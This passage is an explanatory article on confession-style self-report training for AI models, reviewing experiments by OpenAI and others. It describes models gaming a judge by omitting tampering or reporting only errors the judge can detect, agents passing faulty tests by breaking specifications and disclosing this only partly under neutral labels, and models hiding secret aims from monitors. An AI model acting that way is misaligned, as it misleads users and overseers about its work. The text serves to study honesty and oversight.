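If a model wrongly believes that the Tay Bridge collapsed in 1881, it will report in an honest confession that it followed the instruction to be accurate. Li and colleagues showed that such mistaken beliefs are also a problem for training. They chose questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. Training the model to correctly call those answers false largely eliminated the spread of honesty to other tasks, while training it to call them true restored much of that spread.

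So the model learned to report honestly from examples that agreed with its apparent beliefs, even when those beliefs were false. Developers who want a model to admit factual errors need a way for it to discover that it is wrong, because collecting its firmest mistakes and training it to confess them isn't enough.

In the small word-count experiment, untrained models made far fewer false reports when prompted to number every word first. Their confessions had mostly failed because the models hadn't checked their counts. Numbering works for word counts because they can be checked using the text alone. Checking a historical date requires a source, so a better confession procedure might have the model search before it reports.

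In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to make self-report training safer for models that people use. The original method teaches a model to give false answers, and the model then gave false answers to other questions too. On new factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 could answer correctly, a version trained on wrong answers it would never normally give got 48% wrong. A version trained on its own mistakes got 11% wrong, close to the 9% for GPT-4.1 without this training.

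But the safer version, trained on genuine mistakes, was much less honest under pressure. The researchers gave each model a right or wrong answer, told it to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake, then asked whether the answer was true. The version trained on unfamiliar wrong answers said the answer was false 48 percentage points more often when it was wrong than when it was right. For the version trained on genuine mistakes, the difference was 5 points, about the same as without training.

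Without that pressure, both versions rejected 89% of wrong answers that the model would never give. They rejected far fewer of the model's own wrong answers. The version trained on genuine mistakes rejected 47% of them, and the version trained on unfamiliar mistakes rejected 27%. These results come from one model and mostly from one training run for each version.

Trained self-reports can also contain invented faults. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tests an earlier method that trains one adapter on many models with known hidden behaviours, then uses it to make new models describe theirs. The method was almost always right on some models, but on those where it almost never found the real behaviour, more than 95% of its reports described a false one. The paper's new method trains a separate adapter for each model and makes about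 half as many false reports. A caveat that sounds specific therefore needs checking too, especially when training has rewarded the model for finding fault.

### When the judge can be fooled

OpenAI's judge doesn't need to know the right answer, so developers can use confession training on almost any task. It also means the model earns its reward for what the judge accepts as honest. Critics point out that a subtle problem may be hard both to notice and to explain. Suppose the judge would notice some tampering only once in 1,000 times, but would misunderstand an honest explanation of it 5% of the time. The chance that the judge accepts the honest explanation (a) is then 0.95, and the chance that it accepts a confession that omits the tampering (d) is 0.999. The model therefore does better to leave the tampering out and perhaps admit a trivial fault.

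A heavier penalty for omissions would help only if it were very large. Suppose a caught omission loses L points and an accepted report gains one. A report that leaves out the tampering then scores 0.999 − 0.001L on average, while one that admits it scores 0.95, so L would have to be more than 49 for admitting it to score higher. The OpenAI researchers plan to use heavy penalties and to give the judge more computing time than the model it judges. The extra computing time would also make hidden problems easier to notice.

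The same objection applies to factual errors. A model could learn to report whatever the judge would conclude from reading the answer. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong and the judge can recognise 15 of the errors. A model that reports those 15 errors and rates the other 85 answers as correct gets full marks, while one that truthfully reports all 20 risks losing marks on the five the judge can't see. Training a model to report the information it has when the trainers can't check the report is a general problem that AI safety researchers call eliciting latent knowledge.

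The model can't perfectly predict which errors the judge will notice, so admitting all of them may be its safest policy. This argument works well for obvious shortcuts but is weaker when a capable model knows more than its judge. Better judges may also be hard to build. Anthropic researchers found in August 2026 that fine-tuned lie detectors were only slightly better than prompted ones on cases unlike their training data. Lie detectors also check only the claims in a report, so a model can still conceal a great deal by leaving it out.

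### From the confession to the user

An honest confession doesn't help users who never see it. In the weak-judge experiment, the confessions became more accurate while the answers became more misleading. Li and colleagues found that their training changed what GPT-4.1 admitted when questioned, but didn't significantly change how often it completed its secret aim or avoided detection by a monitor.

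Current models often leave known problems out of their ordinary reports. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examines 467 episodes in which AI agents satisfied a faulty test by breaking the specification they were supposed to follow. In 454 of them, the agent recognised the conflict in its written reasoning. The agents told the user about the contradictory test in 238 of those, or about half. Some agents disclosed only part of the problem, often by describing the special case with a neutral phrase such as "compatibility value" and not saying that it broke the specification. These are good cases for confessions because the agent has recognised a problem that the user doesn't know about.

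Showing confessions to users would help, but using them to correct the model could make the confessions less honest. If developers penalise an answer whenever the model confesses a fault in it, the model loses reward for admitting faults, as it did under the shared reward. The newsletter warns that such training would favour both well-behaved models and dishonest ones. Developers could avoid this by using confessions to find and repair faulty tasks and tests.

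User pressure could also affect a confession. The model writes it in the same conversation as the answer, so it can draw on its earlier reasoning and on every objection the user has made. If the user has persuaded the model that the answer is 1881, the model may defend 1881 in its confession too. OpenAI's published tests concern broken instructions and shortcuts, and the small experiment applied pressure through a system prompt rather than a persistent user.

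OpenAI had not deployed confessions in ChatGPT when it announced them in December 2025, according to Particle News' *OpenAI tests confession channel to get AI models to admit misbehavior*. The researchers later wrote that the method needed more study before they would use it in released models.
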